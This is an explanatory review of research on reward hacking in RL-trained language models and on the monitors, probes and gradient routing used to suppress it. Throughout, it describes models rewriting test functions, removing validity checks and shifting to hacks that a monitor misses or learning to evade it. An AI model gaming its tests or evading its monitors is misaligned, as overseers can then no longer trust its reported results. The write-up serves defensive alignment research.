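Errors in a detector or probe do more damage when its output affects training, because training strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded, including any misbehaviour that escapes a penalty. Random misses do little harm as long as misbehaviour still gets less reward on average than honest work. But if the detector consistently misses certain kinds of misbehaviour, training can produce a model that misbehaves only in those ways.

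### How a blind spot grows

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, receives a reward for each response, and becomes more likely to give the kinds of response that scored well. A common way to discourage misbehaviour is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a monitor (a detector or a probe) flags a response.

Suppose a response earns 1 point for passing some tests and loses 1 point if a monitor flags it. Honest responses pass 30% of the time and hacks always pass. At the start of training, 98% of responses are honest, 1.8% use a common hack and 0.2% use a rare one. Two monitors each catch 90% of the hacks and never flag honest responses. One misses a random 10% of all hacks, while the other catches every common hack and misses every rare one.

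A simple model of training multiplies the share of each kind of response by e^(10 × its average reward), then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| | Before training | After training with random misses | After training with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 98% | 99.7% | 31% |
| Common hack | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Rare hack | 0.2% | 0.03% | 69% |
| Share of hacks the monitor catches | 90% | 90% | 0.04% |

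With random misses, both hacks earn 0.1 points on average, less than the 0.3 for an honest attempt, so both become rarer. With the blind spot, the rare hack earns a full point and takes over. The monitor's true positive rate falls from 90% to almost zero even though the monitor hasn't changed. Its flags nearly disappear too, which could look like success.

Random misses can still cause trouble if there are too many. If the monitor caught only 60% of hacks, each hack would earn 0.4 points on average and hacking would spread.

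### Random errors and real monitors

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compared monitors on Qwen3-4B, a small open model learning to solve programming problems. The model can replace the function that runs the tests with its own version. Nobody tells the model about this loophole, and before training it used or tried to use it in only 0.09% of responses. Without a monitor, the model discovered the loophole within about 100 steps in every training run, and the trained models exploited it 79% of the time.

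The researchers made artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, so that 90% or 70% were correct. They also trained a logistic-regression probe. They ran each set-up three times. When the probe supplied the penalty, it classified only 80% of responses correctly, but the trained models hacked 0% of the time. With the 90% monitor, the hacking rate averaged 15%, because the model learned to hack in one of the three runs.

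Accuracy is a misleading way to compare these two monitors. Each run with the probe contained at most three hacks among about 51,000 responses, so nearly all the probe's errors were false alarms. Its 80% accuracy is therefore almost no guide to how many hacks it would miss, whereas the 90% monitor missed one hack in ten.

In the failed run, those misses were enough to make hacking worthwhile. A response earned 0.5 points for correct formatting and 3 more for passing the tests, and a flag subtracted 3. A hack earned 3.5 points if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if the monitor caught it, or 0.8 on average. A wrong answer usually earned 0.5. An honest attempt also averages 0.8 if the model solves 20% of the problems, which was roughly its success rate before training, so with the 90% monitor, hacking and honest attempts started with about the same average reward.

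Three runs are too few to establish that the probe was better. If each run had a one-in-three chance of learning to hack, all three would still avoid it 30% of the time. Of all the runs with a penalty, at any accuracy, the failed run was also the only one in which hacking exceeded 20%. No run with the 70% monitor failed this way, although a hack earned 1.4 points on average under it.

The probe also had good training data, with examples of the same loophole and two similar ones, all labelled by running the real tests. The experiment therefore tests the probe's own mistakes rather than mistakes inherited from a faulty detector.

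#### Ten runs instead of three

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) got a different ranking in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, which used ten runs per set-up. This time they trained the main probe on other kinds of data, and they also tested an LLM judge. The random-error monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as the probe and the judge at preventing hacking and preserving coding ability, even where the probe or judge had been more accurate beforehand. In most runs with the probe or judge, the model still learned to hack.

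Wong and colleagues conclude that having uncorrelated errors may matter more for a monitor than being accurate before training. The earlier result is compatible with this if the first probe flagged every hack that earned reward. When they trained a new probe on hacks from the same environment, it again suppressed hacking. The random-error monitors are only a benchmark, since making one requires the true labels.

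A monitor's accuracy before training also poorly predicted its usefulness in other comparisons. Four LLM judges had similar accuracy beforehand, but the trained model solved 19.4% of test problems when GLM 5.1 was the judge and 12.7% when Qwen3 235B was. In another task, the model wrote short biographies and could raise its reward by inventing facts. The probe caught 68% of hallucinations in its training dataset but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. An improved set-up with this probe reduced hacking by only 9 percentage points, while the best judge reduced it by 86 points.

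The conference abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, listed for ICML 2026, reports a reduction in hacking from 70–100% to 0% in the biography task and a medical task. The November 2026 version makes the more cautious claim that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance.

Wong and colleagues recommend setting the monitor's threshold low, so that it catches more hacks even though it also raises more false alarms. The opposite suits a direction for a rare behaviour, because random false alarms damage it more than random misses do. Researchers may therefore want to label the training data with a cautious detector, but set a low threshold when they use the resulting probe as a penalty. False alarms still do some harm at that stage, because they discourage good solutions. The strength of the penalty also matters.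 When Wong and colleagues doubled its weight and made it proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers.

### Penalties trained on incomplete and corrected labels

Jiang and colleagues provide a more direct test of how label errors carry over into training. They trained probes on the original *HACKTRACE* labels, which missed about a fifth of the read-only shortcuts, and on the corrected ones, then used the probes as penalties in the read-only version of the task. The reward was

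*R* − λψ,

where *R* is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is the probe's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows results on new problems with λ = 10. Cheating is a share of passing solutions, and honest passes are a share of all attempts. The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token.

| Penalty | Labels | Cheating, steps 20–120 | Honest passes, steps 20–120 | Cheating, steps 260–360 | Honest passes, steps 260–360 |
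|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.1% | 8.3% | – | – |
| Self-report probe | Original | 3.8% | 26.7% | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| Self-report probe | Corrected | 3.9% | 32.8% | 0.5% | 26.2% |
| Attention probe | Original | 4.7% | 28.7% | 0.6% | 24.3% |
| MultiMax | Corrected | 1.5% | 30.8% | 0.8% | 19.9% |

Correcting the labels hardly changed how much cheating the self-report probe let through, but in longer training it made a large difference to honest work, which a lab tracking only cheating would not have noticed. With the original labels, honest passes fell to 6.2%, and by step 360 about 90% of attempts contained no program at all.

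False penalties are the likely cause. In the second half of the first 120 steps, the self-report probe trained on the original labels penalised honest passing solutions by an average of 1.99 points, while passing the tests earned only 1. These solutions had an average score of only about 0.2, but the penalty was 10 times the score. A yes-or-no monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged fewer than 3% of them. Late in training, the probe still ranked cheating solutions above honest ones with an AUROC of 0.93. When the penalty uses the raw score, honest solutions must score close to zero as well as lower than cheating ones.

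It is unclear why the corrected labels prevented this collapse. The run with the attention probe used the original labels and kept most of its honest passes, so the label errors alone were not enough to cause it. Penalising only self-report scores above 0.5 also helped, with 17.1% honest passes in steps 260–360, but 5.2% of passing solutions cheated.

The penalty also has to be large enough. With λ = 0.5, a hack that receives the maximum penalty still keeps half a point, more than an honest failure earns. At this strength, when some training problems could be passed only with a shortcut, 81% of passing solutions were hacks under the attention probe, about the same as with no penalty. Models can also learn to evade the monitor that penalises them. When Jiang and colleagues used a word-frequency classifier as the monitor, its AUROC on the model's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14.

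These experiments cover only a mild gap in the labels, because the read-only shortcuts that the labels missed used the same techniques as the ones they caught. Jiang and colleagues did not use their success-trained probes as penalties. When the tests were editable, those probes scored failed hacks lower than honest programs, so training against the scores might penalise honest programs more than failed hacks.

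### Routing flagged examples into removable parameters

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested monitors with deliberate blind spots. In their main task, Qwen3-8B has to combine some integers into an expression that equals a target, using each integer once. It returns both its solution and the function that tests the solution, so it can cheat in three ways:

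- replace the test with one that always passes
- remove the check that each integer appears only once
- substitute an easier puzzle.

The monitor catches every always-passing test and none of the other hacks. Before reinforcement learning, the model hacked in 4.7% of responses, and fewer than half of those hacks were always-passing tests.

When Ward and Hu's team penalised flagged responses, the model stopped using always-passing tests altogether. Instead, it removed the check on the integers in about 26% of responses. Penalties of different sizes gave similar results. Anyone relying on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer hacked.

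Gradient routing uses the same monitor but leaves the reward alone. A gradient is the adjustment to a model's parameters that a training example calls for, and routing means choosing which parameters receive it. The version that Ward and colleagues propose has five steps:

1. Freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons, one to keep and one to remove later.
2. Let the model attempt the task with both sets switched on.
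3. Use unflagged responses to update both sets. Use flagged responses to update only the removable set, at double strength.
4. Meanwhile, also train the model with only the permanent set switched on, on a separate task that offers no opportunity to hack.
5. Delete the removable set after training.

A flagged hack earns the same reward as an unflagged one, so the model gains nothing by switching to hacks that the monitor misses. With the removable neurons in place, the trained model used always-passing tests in up to 38% of responses. Deleting those neurons reduced hacking of every kind to nearly zero. The model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training, in a version of the task where hacking was impossible. When the researchers updated both sets of neurons on every response and then deleted one set, the model still hacked about 22% of the time, so the routing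 contributed to the reduction.

Ward and colleagues also tried adding a difference-of-means direction for hacking to the activations during training and removing it afterwards. If the added direction already pushes the model towards hacking, the parameters need to change less to produce it. The method reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with routing.

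#### Hacks the monitor never flags

The puzzle result is weak evidence that routing removes unflagged hacks, because those hacks never became common. The model was already earning full reward with always-passing tests, so training put little pressure on it to find another strategy.

Six simpler tasks with a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M, provide a better test. In one, the model answers questions such as what colour a banana is and earns a bonus for adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor flags all of these except "indeed". Penalising flagged answers taught the model to say "indeed" consistently. With routing, the model produced both flagged and unflagged hacks throughout training in some of the six tasks, and deleting the removable neurons suppressed both. These runs also penalised flagged responses while only the permanent neurons were on, so they do not test routing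 alone.

Routing can affect unflagged hacks if they rely on some of the same features as flagged ones. Once the removable neurons make hacking likely, an unflagged hack may need only a small further change, or may mostly strengthen features those neurons already contain. Ward and colleagues say their evidence for these explanations is limited. If unflagged hacks work quite differently from flagged ones, the permanent neurons may learn them, in which case deleting the removable neurons will not help.

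In a larger experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained hacks, and the researchers labelled a random 20% of those. When they instructed the model to hack, it did so on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Without that instruction, most methods produced little hacking, and the differences between them were unclear. Each method was run only once. Because the missing labels were random, the experiment also does not test the effect of a blind spot in the detector.

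All the monitors in the reinforcement-learning experiments were simple rules, and Ward and colleagues chose tasks in which penalties were known to fail. They did not measure how often penalties fail in practice. False alarms could also harm routing. If the monitor flags an honest solution, only the removable neurons learn from it, and deleting them discards what they learned. The monitor in the puzzle task raised no false alarms, so that task did not test this risk.

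### Replacing the monitor with written examples

Routing still needs a monitor to decide which responses to route. Ward and colleagues cite a concurrent blog post whose author instead sorted responses with a steering vector computed from about 20 pairs of cheating and clean solutions. The experiment used Qwen3-4B and the test-overwriting loophole described above.

Hacking fell from 32% without routing to zero with routing, but a vector based on vampires and werewolves did just as well. To save time, each training batch had been supplemented with hacking solutions from another source, but no honest solutions from that source. The vector therefore only had to separate the added text from the model's own, which even a vector for an unrelated concept could do.

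Once the model generated all of the solutions itself, none of the vectors sorted them well. On an F-score that gives extra weight to precision, where 1 is perfect, no vector from the written pairs reached 0.5. A direction computed from the true labels reached only 0.69, so missing labels were only part of the problem. The vectors also proved too imprecise for routing in full training runs.

The author then used the vector to set the starting values of the two sets of new parameters, without any sorting. Deleting one set reduced hacking from 53% to 20%. But reversing the vector's sign gave a similar rate, 22%, in tests with only 32 prompts, so the vector's meaning may have contributed little.

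Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, had more success with a direction that lowers rewards. They computed it from 60 pairs of sentences about taking shortcuts, none of which involved programming. One pair contrasts a plan to close support tickets without fixing anything with a plan to fix the underlying problem. No detector labelled these sentences, so detector errors could not contaminate the direction. The main risk was that the direction would not match real hacks in code.

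The researchers compare each response's score along the direction with the scores of the other responses in its group. If a response is *z* standard deviations above average, they multiply its reward by

1 − 2σ(*z*).

Wu and Tang's method leaves rewards unchanged for responses that score below average. A hack that earned 3.5 points and scores one standard deviation above average ends up with −1.6. They describe taking the score from the prompt's last token, but that would give every response to a problem the same score, so the score presumably depends on the response too.

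The table shows how often the trained models hacked when they could rewrite the tests.

| Method | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Removing the direction from activations while the model generates training responses | 72.3% | 53.4% |
| Penalty from an LLM judge | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Reward reduced by the shortcut score | 24.9% | 15.1% |

The method also reduced hacking from 79% to 18% on Qwen3-4B, the model used in the blog post. Hacking may have persisted partly because the scores are relative. If every response to a problem is a hack, those with below-average scores keep their full reward.

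The shortcut direction separated hacks from other responses with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57. The high AUROC can be consistent with the blog post's poor F-scores if hacks are rare. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a threshold that catches 90% of hacks also flags about 8% of other responses. When 2% of responses are hacks, only 18% of the flags are then correct. That is too imprecise for routing, but Wu and Tang only need to rank responses.

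All the hacks in Wu and Tang's experiments involved rewriting the test function, so their results cannot show whether the shortcut direction also covers other kinds of hack, or whether training would push the model towards kinds the direction misses.
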